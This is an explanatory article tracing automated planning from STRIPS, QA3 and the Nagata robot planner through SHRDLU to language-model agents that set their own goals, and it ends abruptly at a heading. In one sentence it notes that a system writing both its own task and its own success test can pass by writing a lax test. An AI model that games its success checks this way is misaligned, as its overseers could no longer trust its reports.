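# Planning and agents that set their own goals: from STRIPS and the Nagata robot planner to open-ended task generation

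## What a planner is given and what it must find

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a set of possible actions and a condition that somebody wants to be true, and searches for a sequence of actions that would make that condition true. People have used planners for practical jobs for decades. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) lists planners for jobs including overhauling electricity turbines and sequencing the activities of the Voyager spacecraft.

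In nearly all of these programs, a person supplies the condition. A smaller body of work, almost as old, concerns programs that also produce the condition. *Robot Planning System Based on Problem Solvers* (Nagata, Yamazaki and Tsukamoto, 1973) described a block-moving robot whose software worked out a suitable goal from a person's order. At the other extreme, in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding assistant controlled a body on a simulated island for thirty hours without being given a task. Distinguishing such systems requires a fairly exact idea of what a goal is, which a toy problem can provide.

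### Three blocks and a hand

Tate, in *A Review of Knowledge-Based Planning Techniques*, writes that the tradition of using block-stacking examples has made planners easier to compare, but that these examples barely show the benefits of more sophisticated planners. Under the rules in Russell and Norvig's *Classical Planning* (2010), only one block fits directly on another, and the robot's hand can lift one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) include a three-block version small enough to write out in full.

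A *state* is a description of how the world is at one moment, and planners write it as a list of facts. At the start all three blocks stand on the table with nothing on them and the hand is empty:

```
ontable(a)  ontable(b)  ontable(c)
clear(a)    clear(b)    clear(c)    handempty
```

Any fact missing from the list counts as false, so there is no need to list that a is not on b. The *goal* is a condition to make true. Here it is a tower with a on top and c at the bottom, written as `on(a,b)`, `on(b,c)` and `ontable(c)`.

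An *action schema* is a template for an action. It has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which consist of facts to delete from the state and facts to add to it. The tower needs two schemas:

```
pickup(x)
  needs:    ontable(x), clear(x), handempty
  deletes:  ontable(x), clear(x), handempty
  adds:     holding(x)

stack(x,y)
  needs:    holding(x), clear(y)
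  deletes:  holding(x), clear(y)
  adds:     on(x,y), clear(x), handempty
```

The other two schemas are for lifting a block off another block and for putting a block down on the table. Filling in the names of the three blocks turns the four schemas into 18 specific actions. Any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays the same.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the present state to one in which the goal holds. This one takes four steps:

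| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ontable(a), ontable(b), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(b), clear(c), handempty |
| pickup(b) | ontable(a), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(c), holding(b) |
| stack(b,c) | ontable(a), ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(a), clear(b), handempty |
| pickup(a) | ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(b), holding(a) |
| stack(a,b) | ontable(c), on(b,c), on(a,b), clear(a), handempty |

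The order of actions matters. If the hand puts a on b first, `on(a,b)` becomes true, but `clear(b)` becomes false, so the hand cannot perform `pickup(b)`. It has to take a off b before it can put b on c. A program can discover this without moving any blocks, by stepping through the plan and checking each action's preconditions when its turn comes. Hendler and colleagues call this check temporal projection. If every action can happen in its turn and the goal holds at the end, the plan is a solution.

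### The planning triple

The blocks problem came in three parts, and so does every classical planning problem. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the paper that introduced the best-known early robot planner, list them as an initial model of the world, a set of actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal condition. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, gives the modern form:

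$$P = (\Sigma, s_0, S_g), \qquad \Sigma = (S, A, \gamma)$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial state and $S_g$ is the set of all states in which the goal holds. The first part, $\Sigma$, bundles the possible states $S$ and the actions $A$ with a function $\gamma$ that gives the state resulting from each action. The function has no value where an action cannot happen, as with `pickup(b)` when a sits on b. Write $\gamma(s_0,\pi)$ for the state that a plan $\pi$ ends in. The plan solves the problem if

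$$\gamma(s_0,\pi) \in S_g.$$

$S_g$ is a set because more than one state can satisfy a goal. The three-block world has 22 states, counting those with a block in the hand. A goal that specifies the full tower holds in exactly one of them. The weaker goal `on(a,b)` holds in four, since c may be on the table by itself, under b, on top of a or in the hand. This goal leaves the position of c to the planner, and most goals outside toy worlds leave far more open.

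In this scheme, the goal both guides the search and defines success. A program can compare the final state with the goal fact by fact, so nobody has to judge the result. This comparison no longer works when goals are English sentences.

Finding the plan can still be hard. A problem with ten blocks has more than 100 million states. According to Russell and Norvig, finding some plan in the blocks world is computationally easy, but deciding whether there is a plan of at most a given length is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

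According to Nau's list, classical planning also assumes that the world is finite and fully visible, that only the one agent's actions change it, and that each action has exactly the predicted result. The last assumption fails when a real robot's gripper slips. Early researchers knew how narrow these assumptions were. Plans of the period had single robots pursuing single goals in static environments, and Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, suggested that people might one day describe such plans as "simple".

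$S_g$ is supplied with the problem, and nothing in the triple produces it. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) sent a robot to room R2 by giving it the formula `INROOM(ROBOT,R2)`, and the planner then found the actions to get there. Planners do create *subgoals*, such as `holding(a)` when the hand must hold a before stacking it on b. But the planner derives subgoals from the action schemas and the goal it was given, so it still hasn't chosen a goal of its own. If the person withdraws the goal, there is no longer a reason to pursue the subgoals.

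Most later systems share this feature. Cloos and colleagues observe that instructions, demonstrations, reward functions or benchmarks normally determine in advance what counts as success for an artificial agent. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes recent agents as able to plan, use tools and break tasks down, but still dependent on outside instructions. This seems right as an account of how people ordinarily use these systems, but there are exceptions.

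### Where the goal comes from

A system can get a goal in at least five ways. They differ in how much the designer leaves to the system, but the designer always fixes something.

| How the goal arises | Example with the blocks | What the designer still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A person states it as a condition | Someone types `on(a,b)` and `on(b,c)` | The facts and actions that the program can express |
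| The system works it out from an order | Someone asks for "a tower", and the program settles which block goes where | The rules for turning orders into conditions |
| The system selects it from a list, or an event triggers it | The tower falls over, and a stored rule makes rebuilding it the new goal | The list and the rules |
| The system picks it as interesting or learnable | The program practises three-block towers because its success rate on them is rising | The measure of interest, and usually the range of goals to measure |
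| The system writes it from scratch, with its own test of success | The program writes "lay the blocks in a straight line" and decides how straight is straight enough | The model, its training, its instructions and its tools |

The fourth way overlaps with the fifth, because a program can look for learnable tasks on a finished list or make up new ones. In the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that keep the pool of tasks fixed and adapt which ones the agent sees from methods that create tasks near the limit of what the agent can currently do. They add that even where the agent and its tasks change together, people have usually designed how they change.

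A *task* consists of a goal, a setting in which to reach it, and a way to tell whether it has been reached. The fifth way, in the last row, differs from the others because the system supplies all three, so it can pass by writing a lax test.

One guard against this is to make the system state its goal formally. *EnactToM* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, in which several agents must reason about what the others know. A language model writes each task by starting with a goal in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and deriving the English description from it so that the two match. While the model writes, people supply only the category of task, cooperative or mixed, and a depth of reasoning from one to three. But the designers had already filled the workspace with example tasks and lists of the available facts and actions, and the model can submit only tasks that have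 passed both a judge and a test run.

The island experiment leaves more open, but the designers' part is still easy to find. In the main runs, the agent's files described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description and with a shorter system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads first). Those agents still had a model that a company had trained, a body with six commands and a loop that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), who built a small agent that sets its own tasks, write in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that "there is no absolute open-endedness." Whether a goal that arises within such limits can still be the system's own is partly a philosophical question, and the table does not settle it.

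### Policies, rewards and language-model agents

The planner in the blocks example has action schemas, so it can work out how to build the tower before it moves. Many systems that choose their own goals have no such schemas and must learn by acting.

They learn a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. A plan is a fixed list of actions for one starting state, so if someone knocks b off c halfway through, the rest of the list is useless. A policy still gives an action, because the action depends only on the current state.

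A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. For the tower the rule might pay 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to more of them. Usually the aim is to make the expected value of

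$$r_1 + \beta r_2 + \beta^2 r_3 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the successive rewards and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more.

A hand that moves three blocks at random will soon build the tower and earn the reward. With ten blocks, it will almost never reach the one rewarded tower among 100 million states, and a learner that receives only zeros has nothing to learn from. Easier intermediate goals would help, which is one practical reason to let a system set its own goals. The system then needs a policy that takes the goal as a second input, so that the same policy can attempt `on(a,b)` now and `on(c,a)` later.

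Another remedy is to reward the agent for something that needs no outside task, such as reaching unfamiliar states. A built-in signal like this is called *intrinsic motivation*. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such signals reward individual actions, whereas a language model can state an entire goal in a sentence.

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. By itself, it answers and stops. A *language-model agent* runs such a model in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can act. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on lowering the carbon emissions of these agents, describes how they usually work. The user's first request gives the goal, the requirements and the expected outcome. The agent then plans, calls tools, checks intermediate results and retries failed steps until it has a result to return.

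In the agent that Nachkov and colleagues built, the model writes out some reasoning and then a piece of code. An ordinary program runs the code and appends the output to the text that the model reads on its next turn. This growing text serves as short-term memory within a run. Only a file is kept between runs, and the agent must decide for itself what to write there. The model does not change, so anything the agent has learned from earlier runs has to be in the file. The agent sets its goal in a step added at the start, where the model writes down a task before solving anything. If the user has supplied a task, the model may refine, alter or replace it.

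A language-model agent also has a policy in the broad sense, which takes the text so far as input and outputs the next action. Reinforcement learning can train this policy like any other. Unlike a planner, the agent has no built-in goal test. Its goal is usually a sentence, and a *verifier* (a program, another model or a person) has to decide whether the agent has achieved it.

### Ten systems from 1969 to 2026

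- **1969:** QA3, Cordell Green's theorem prover, finds a plan by proving that a state exists in which the goal holds.
- **1971:** STRIPS, by Fikes and Nilsson, searches for actions that turn the initial state into one that satisfies a given goal.
- **1973:** The planner of Nagata and colleagues works out a goal state from an order and then the steps to reach it.
- **1987:** PRS, by Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, picks stored procedures in response to its current goals and to events.
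- **2007:** Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, steers a robot towards activities in which its predictions are improving fastest.
- **2011:** PowerPlay, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, looks for a task that its solver cannot yet do, together with a change to the solver that fixes this without undoing earlier skills.
- **2019:** POET generates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them.
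- **2023:** Voyager asks a language model which task to attempt next in the game Minecraft.
- **2025:** Absolute Zero trains one language model both to set coding problems and to solve them.
- **2026:** Eko, the island agent of Cloos and colleagues, receives a body, a memory and no task.

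## How STRIPS finds a plan for a given goal

QA3, the oldest system in that list, was a theorem prover, and its plans were by-products of proofs. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gives the example of an object that a robot can push from b to c and from c to d. Three statements describe the situation, each with a term for the state it applies to:

```
AT(object1, b, s1)
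for every s: if AT(object1,b,s) then AT(object1,c, push(object1,b,c,s))
for every s: if AT(object1,c,s) then AT(object1,d, push(object1,c,d,s))
```

Here `push(object1,b,c,s)` stands for the state that results from making the push in state s. The goal becomes a claim to prove, namely that there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 assumes that there is no such state and looks for a contradiction. By the third statement, the object can then never be at c. By the second, it can never be at b, yet the first puts it at b in s1. Along the way the program keeps a record of what s would have to be, and when it reaches the contradiction the record is

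```
push(object1,c,d, push(object1,b,c,s1))
```

Read from the inside out, this is the plan: push the object from b to c, then from c to d.

The difficulty is keeping track of everything an action doesn't change. When a robot drives across a room, the boxes stay where they are, but QA3 cannot use that fact unless somebody has written an axiom for it. Fikes and Nilsson give the one needed for driving: if an object is at x before the robot goes from y to z, it is at x afterwards. The prover may then have to apply this axiom after every drive, so a plan with ten drives before a push could require ten small proofs that the box hasn't moved. Researchers call this the *frame problem*. Fikes and Nilsson also objected that QA3 mixed two searches, one for a sequence of actions and one for a proof that some condition holds in a single state.

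### Add lists and delete lists

STRIPS separates the two searches. Its action schemas work like `pickup` and `stack` in the blocks example, with a *delete list* and an *add list* for the facts that change. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the new state is

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),$$

which is $s$ without the facts on the delete list and with those on the add list. No axioms about unmoved boxes are needed, because the program simply carries the remaining facts over. STRIPS still calls QA3, but only to find out whether a precondition or the goal follows from the facts of one state.

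This was more a working convention than a theory. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe their solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed" and add that a satisfactory formal account took many years. Facts that follow from other facts were one source of trouble. If the state records that two boxes are next to each other because of their positions, moving one box makes that record false as well. The 1970 design dealt with this by storing each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on.

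### Fetching a box, step by step

Fikes and Nilsson developed STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot called Shakey, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator. It had a television camera that shook when the cart moved, hence the name. Fikes and colleagues explain the search with a small problem. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and the goal is to have some box in R1. There are two action schemas:

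```
GOTHRU(d,x,y)        go through door d from room x to room y
  needs:    INROOM(ROBOT,x), CONNECTS(d,x,y)
  deletes:  INROOM(ROBOT,anything)
  adds:     INROOM(ROBOT,y)

PUSHTHRU(b,d,x,y)    push b through door d from room x to room y
  needs:    INROOM(b,x), INROOM(ROBOT,x), CONNECTS(d,x,y)
  deletes:  INROOM(ROBOT,anything), INROOM(b,anything)
  adds:     INROOM(ROBOT,y), INROOM(b,y)
```

STRIPS has to delete old facts before it adds new ones. `GOTHRU` deletes every fact about which room the robot is in, so if the program added the new room first, it would delete that too and have no record of where the robot is.

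STRIPS works by *means-ends analysis*: it looks for a difference between the present state and the goal, picks an action that would reduce the difference, and makes that action's preconditions the next subgoal. The method comes from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. On the box problem it goes like this:

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal in the initial state and fails. The proof would go through if the state contained `INROOM(BOX1,R1)`.
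2. `PUSHTHRU` can add that fact. Its preconditions become a subgoal: the box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to R1.
3. This fails too. The box is in R2 and door D1 connects R2 to R1, so only `INROOM(ROBOT,R2)` is missing.
4. `GOTHRU` can add that. It needs the robot to be in a room with a door to R2, which is already true.
5. STRIPS applies `GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2)` to its description of the world. The subgoal from step 2 now holds, so it applies `PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1)`.
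6. It tries the original goal again, and this time the proof succeeds.

The states along the way are:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | INROOM(ROBOT,R1), INROOM(BOX1,R2), BOX(BOX1), CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2), CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) |
| GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) | INROOM(ROBOT,R2), INROOM(BOX1,R2), BOX(BOX1), CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2), CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) |
| PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1) | INROOM(ROBOT,R1), INROOM(BOX1,R1), BOX(BOX1), CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2), CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) |

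All three states also contain a rule that doors connect rooms in both directions. STRIPS never considers going through door D2, because doing so wouldn't supply any missing fact, but a program that tried every possible action from the start would have to consider it. In larger problems, several actions can usually supply a missing fact, so STRIPS builds a tree of alternatives and may have to backtrack from some branches.

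### Two subgoals that interfere

STRIPS chooses actions by their add lists. The retrospective mentions in a footnote that this ignores the delete lists, so an action chosen to supply one fact may destroy another that the plan relies on. This can happen with only three blocks. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) describes the standard case, which planning researchers call the *Sussman anomaly*. Block c is on a, and b is by itself on the table. The goal is `on(a,b)` and `on(b,c)`, the same tower as before.

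If a planner achieves `on(a,b)` first, it takes c off a, puts c on the table and stacks a on b. To put b on c, it must then take a off b, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved. If it starts with `on(b,c)` instead, it stacks b on c, which is still on a, and must then take b off c again to reach a.

The shortest solution switches between the subgoals:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
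| (start) | on(c,a), ontable(a), ontable(b), clear(c), clear(b), handempty |
| unstack(c,a) | ontable(a), ontable(b), clear(a), clear(b), holding(c) |
| putdown(c) | ontable(a), ontable(b), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(b), clear(c), handempty |
| pickup(b) | ontable(a), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(c), holding(b) |
| stack(b,c) | ontable(a), ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(a), clear(b), handempty |
| pickup(a) | ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(b), holding(a) |
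| stack(a,b) | ontable(c), on(b,c), on(a,b), clear(a), handempty |

The first two actions prepare for `on(a,b)`, the next two achieve `on(b,c)`, and the last two achieve `on(a,b)`. A planner that achieves `on(a,b)` first can still build the tower, but it has to undo `on(a,b)` to achieve `on(b,c)` and then achieve `on(a,b)` again, which takes ten actions instead of six.

Chapman credits the planning researcher Earl Sacerdoti with the remedy, which is to leave the order of the steps open while building the plan. The planner orders two steps only when one would interfere with the other. Here `stack(a,b)` makes b unavailable for lifting, so `pickup(b)` must come before it. Similarly, `stack(b,c)` covers c, so `unstack(c,a)` must come before `stack(b,c)`. Because there is only one hand, these two constraints determine the whole order. Chapman's own planner, TWEAK, works this way, and he proved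 that it finds a plan whenever one exists. He acknowledged, however, that TWEAK's descriptions of actions are too simple for most real domains.

### When the robot meets a surprise

A finished plan can still fail when the robot carries it out, because a wheel slips or somebody has moved a box. Making a new plan after every action would deal with this, but Fikes and colleagues thought it too inefficient. They wrote a second program, PLANEX, to supervise the robot as it followed the plan.

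PLANEX works from a *triangle table*, a triangular grid with one column per action. Each column lists the facts that its action adds and shows how long they survive the later actions. The table also marks the facts that later actions need. From these marks PLANEX can read off, for every point in the plan, exactly what must be true for the rest to work. For the box problem:

| Steps still to do | What must hold now |
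|---|---|
| none | BOX1 is in R1 |
| PUSHTHRU | The robot and BOX1 are in R2, and D1 connects R2 to R1 |
| GOTHRU, then PUSHTHRU | The robot is in R1, BOX1 is in R2, and D1 connects the two rooms |

After each action, PLANEX checks these conditions from the goal (the top row here) down until it finds a row that holds. The robot then performs the first action in that row. If somebody has already carried the box into R1, the top row holds and the robot stops. If the push fails and leaves both robot and box in R2, the second row still holds, so the robot pushes again. PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan only when no row holds.

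STRIPS makes the plan more flexible by replacing the names of particular rooms and boxes with variables. It gives each occurrence of a name its own variable, then repeats the original proofs to find which variables must be equal. In the box plan, the robot has to enter the room where the box is, but it can push the box into a different room from the one it came from. The general plan therefore lets the robot enter any neighbouring room and push a box from there into any adjoining room.

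Generalising a plan can introduce errors. In a plan for pushing two boxes to two places, both variables could originally stand for the same box, which would then end up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by keeping the earlier position only if the boxes are different.

In *Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues described how they expected a test to go in Shakey's seven-room environment, which the robot's model represented with 170 axioms. Shakey was to enter the room with the clock and use a box to block a door. Once it was on its way, the experimenters would put a box it didn't know about in front of the door it was heading for. Shakey's camera would detect the box, and PLANEX would reroute the robot through the computer room by putting different rooms and doors into the same general plan. Fikes and colleagues later reported a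 filmed run with the same kind of recovery, in which Shakey found a box blocking the door to its target room and went there through a fourth room instead.

They also tested whether stored plans helped with later problems by giving STRIPS five problems in a row, with and without access to its earlier general plans. The times are minutes and seconds of planning on a PDP-10 computer, including the time to generalise each plan but not the time the robot spent driving.

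| Problem | Without stored plans | With stored plans | Actions in the plan found with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 3:05 | 4 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 6 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 5 |
| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 6 |
| 5 | not solved | 9:13 | 11 |

The gain in the third problem is small. The larger gains are probably near the best case, since the group designed the sequence to demonstrate different uses of stored plans. In another series of eight problems, STRIPS worked up to a 19-action plan for fetching three boxes from three rooms and pushing them together.

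LAWALY, a rival planner that Laurent Siklóssy and John Dreussi published in 1973, did not need such a course of lessons. It turned the descriptions of a robot's actions into procedures before it received any particular task, and it routinely solved simulated tasks of several hundred steps.

Shakey's plans still assumed one robot, one given goal and a static world. PLANEX relaxed only the static-world assumption, and only slightly. It could respond to a moved box, but it assumed its sensor readings were correct and could not drop or replace the goal. Fikes and Nilsson added in 1993 that STRIPS had treated every action as instantaneous and allowed only one at a time. They thought such severe simplifications may have been necessary for any early progress.

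### How hard planning is

Even with these simplifications, planning in general is very hard. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, when states consist of plain true-or-false facts, deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, such as finding short plans in the blocks world, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder.

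A short planning problem can have a very long solution. For example, an agent might have to turn on a row of $n$ switches that all start off. It can turn a switch on only when every switch before it is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. Each action therefore adds one to the binary number the switches represent, so turning them all on takes $2^n - 1$ actions, or 1,048,575 for 20 switches.

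This result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Planners take advantage of this by estimating how far each state is from the goal and trying the promising ones first. A well-known estimate does deliberately what STRIPS did as a shortcut, and ignores the delete lists. It gives each fact $p$ a cost:

$$c(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ is already true} \\ \min\limits_{a \text{ adds } p} \Bigl(1 + \sum\limits_{q \in \mathrm{pre}(a)} c(q)\Bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

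The estimate for a state is the sum of the action counts for each goal fact. In the Sussman anomaly, the count is 3 for `on(a,b)` (unstack c, pick up a, stack a on b) and 2 for `on(b,c)`. The total of 5 is one less than the true number because it leaves out putting c down, which the hand must do before it can lift anything else.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared this estimate with the lengths of the shortest plans in three kinds of problem. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the estimate ranked every problem correctly by difficulty. A model they trained for the same task reached 0.40. The problems were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 steps.

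### Language models on the same problems

For several years, tests suggested that large language models could not plan reliably. Many of these tests used PlanBench, a 2023 collection whose blocks problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new, much harder problems of eight kinds, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per problem and could not use tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

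| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |

By early 2026 the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had overtaken a competition-winning planner on ordinary descriptions and come within three problems of it on scrambled ones. It did not lead on every type of problem. It solved 45 problems about collecting spanners, compared with the planner's 30, but only 16 about several planetary rovers gathering samples, compared with the planner's 31.

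Recognising familiar puzzles under the new names can't account for most of the model's success on scrambled problems. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including the blocks world. But scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in total across those four kinds and by seven across the other four.

Weaker models depend far more on the names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solves 92% of a set of small blocks puzzles, but only 18% of the same puzzles with the names changed. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, does well on both, but it typically uses 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve a renamed puzzle. More recently, Debnath and colleagues renamed all the facts in their blocks problems, and the share of valid plans fell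 from 67.5% to 40%. But they had capped the model's output at 2,048 tokens, far fewer than QwQ-32B typically used, so their result is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, without any help, on four of its problem sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved every problem in three of the sets when it used a system that expresses the problems in PDDL.

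Classical planners still need far fewer computing resources than language models. In a comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every answer through VAL, a program that checks plans against the formal description of the problem. VAL can do this because each problem's goal is already written in PDDL.

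## From an order to a goal state: the Nagata robot planner

People usually ask for "a tower" or "a red block on a blue one" rather than giving orders in PDDL, so the request has to be turned into a condition before a planner can start. In 1973 Nagata and colleagues used a separate program for this step in their robot, which had a hand and an eye. That program, GOAL-FINDER, decided on a goal state that suited an order. The other program, JOB-SCHEDULER, then produced a sequence of jobs that would bring about this state within the constraints of the blocks world.

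The abstract of their paper refers to "an order of an operator". Here "operator" almost certainly means the person in charge of the robot. Planning papers of the time often used the word for an action schema, but an action schema can't give orders. The company Perceptronics also used "operator" for a person in *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators* (1976). In its design, the operator gives commands in terms of the task, and the system turns them into a detailed plan.

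### Two kinds of theorem prover

GOAL-FINDER consisted mainly of a theorem prover that used *resolution*, while the prover in JOB-SCHEDULER used *pattern matching*. The abstract names these methods but gives no sample order or rule for deciding which goal state is suitable. The example below is therefore invented and shows only how the two methods work in general.

Resolution, which QA3 also used, is a rule for combining two statements. If one contains a claim and the other its denial, the prover removes the claim and the denial and joins what is left. From "A or B" and "not A or C", it concludes "B or C".

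Suppose there are two red blocks, r1 and r2, and two blue ones, b1 and b2, and someone says "put a red block on a blue one". The prover needs a red x and a blue y. Like QA3, it starts by assuming that no such pair exists:

```
1. not red(x) or not blue(y)    assumed, for every x and y
2. red(r1)                      known
3. not blue(y)                  from 1 and 2, with x = r1
4. blue(b1)                     known
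5. contradiction                from 3 and 4, with y = b1
```

The values of x and y give the goal `on(r1,b1)`. If the prover had tried the facts in a different order, the goal could have contained r2 or b2 instead.

Pattern matching is simpler. A pattern is a fact with a gap in it, such as `on(?x,r2)`, and the program searches its list of facts for one that fits. If the list contains `on(b1,r2)`, then b1 fills the gap and is the block in the way. A rule for clearing a block can use this to find something on top of the block, move it away, and repeat until nothing is left on top. Winograd (1973) describes such a rule in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*. If one way of filling a gap leads to a dead end, his program backtracks to that choice and tries the next.

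The frame problem was a good reason not to use resolution for the job sequence. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, counted it among the major disadvantages of planning the way QA3 did. The problem doesn't arise in picking blocks by colour, which involves only one state.

### One order, four goals

Now suppose that r1 stands by itself on the table, and the other three blocks form a tower with r2 at the bottom, b1 in the middle and b2 on top. The order has four candidate goals, one for each pairing of a red block with a blue one:

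| Goal | What the hand has to do | Fewest actions |
|---|---|---|
| `on(r1,b2)` | Stack r1 on the tower | 2 |
| `on(r1,b1)` | Put b2 on the table, then stack r1 on b1 | 4 |
| `on(r2,b1)` | Put b2 and b1 on the table, then stack r2 on b1 | 6 |
| `on(r2,b2)` | Put b2 and b1 on the table, then stack r2 on b2 | 6 |

The proof above settled on `on(r1,b1)`, which takes twice as many actions as necessary. A program that fixes the goal before any planning has happened has no plan lengths to compare. One remedy is to leave the choice to the planner. If $S_{xy}$ is the set of states in which red block $x$ is on blue block $y$, the planner can aim for any state in

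$$S_g = S_{r_1b_1} \cup S_{r_1b_2} \cup S_{r_2b_1} \cup S_{r_2b_2},$$

and the shortest plan for this larger set is the shortest of the four plans in the table. STRIPS could leave a choice open in this way, as with the goal of having *some* box in room R1.

The shortest plan may still be wrong. For example, stacking r1 on b2 makes a tower of four blocks, which is no use to someone who wanted a low, stable pair. To rule out that plan, a program would need information about the purpose of the order.

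Whichever goal state GOAL-FINDER picked, the purpose came from a person, who had already decided that the robot should do something with the blocks. GOAL-FINDER only interpreted that purpose, and without an order it had nothing to work on. The abstract also does not describe it as replacing an order with a different task, as some language-model agents can.

Nagata's related work has the same limit. *A Study of a Memory Structure and Its Application* (Kakikura, Mishima and Nagata, 1973) describes a route-finding robot that took its input in a restricted, English-like language. The robot used inference to resolve ambiguities in the input and in its stored information about its surroundings. *A Method for Solving Conjunctive Goal Problem in Planning* (Nagata and Shan, 1991) describes a way to work out the order in which a robot should achieve the parts of a given goal.

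### How SHRDLU settled vague requests

The best-documented program of the period for interpreting orders is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It displayed a simulated hand and some toy blocks on a television screen, and a person typed to it in English. In March 1974 Winograd lectured on it at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tokyo, where Nagata had worked on the route-finding robot. Winograd (1974) explained in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that SHRDLU kept track of earlier actions and sentences and used them to interpret each new sentence.

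In Winograd's sample dialogue, the program deals with unclear wording in several ways:

| What the person typed | What SHRDLU did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stack up both red blocks and "either a green cube or a pyramid" | Used a green cube | The wording allowed either |
| "grasp the pyramid" | Replied that it didn't understand which pyramid | "The" implies a particular pyramid, and there were three |
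| "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" | Put the pyramid on the block that was in the box | The blue pyramid wasn't on a block, so the other reading made no sense |
| "how many things are on top of green cubes?" | Asked whether this meant directly on the surface or anywhere above | Its rules for using context gave no clear answer |

The refusal depended on the conversation as well as the scene. SHRDLU later accepted the phrase "the pyramid" because it had just mentioned a particular pyramid in an answer.

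SHRDLU could also build things from a definition. The person defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then told the program to build one. It cleared one of the green cubes, stacked the two cubes and put the tall red pyramid on top. The definition didn't specify which pyramid to use, so SHRDLU again chose among goals that fitted the order.

SHRDLU stored its subgoals and could answer questions about them. When the person asked why it had moved an object, it replied that it had done so to get rid of the object. As the person kept asking why, it gave the reasons as clearing the red cube, then putting that cube on a green one, then building the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

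Winograd thought his program made only the most primitive use of what a speaker was trying to achieve. In his example, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish. A program would need to know what people do with tools and polish to tell which is meant, because the grammar is the same in both cases.

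### Language models as translators

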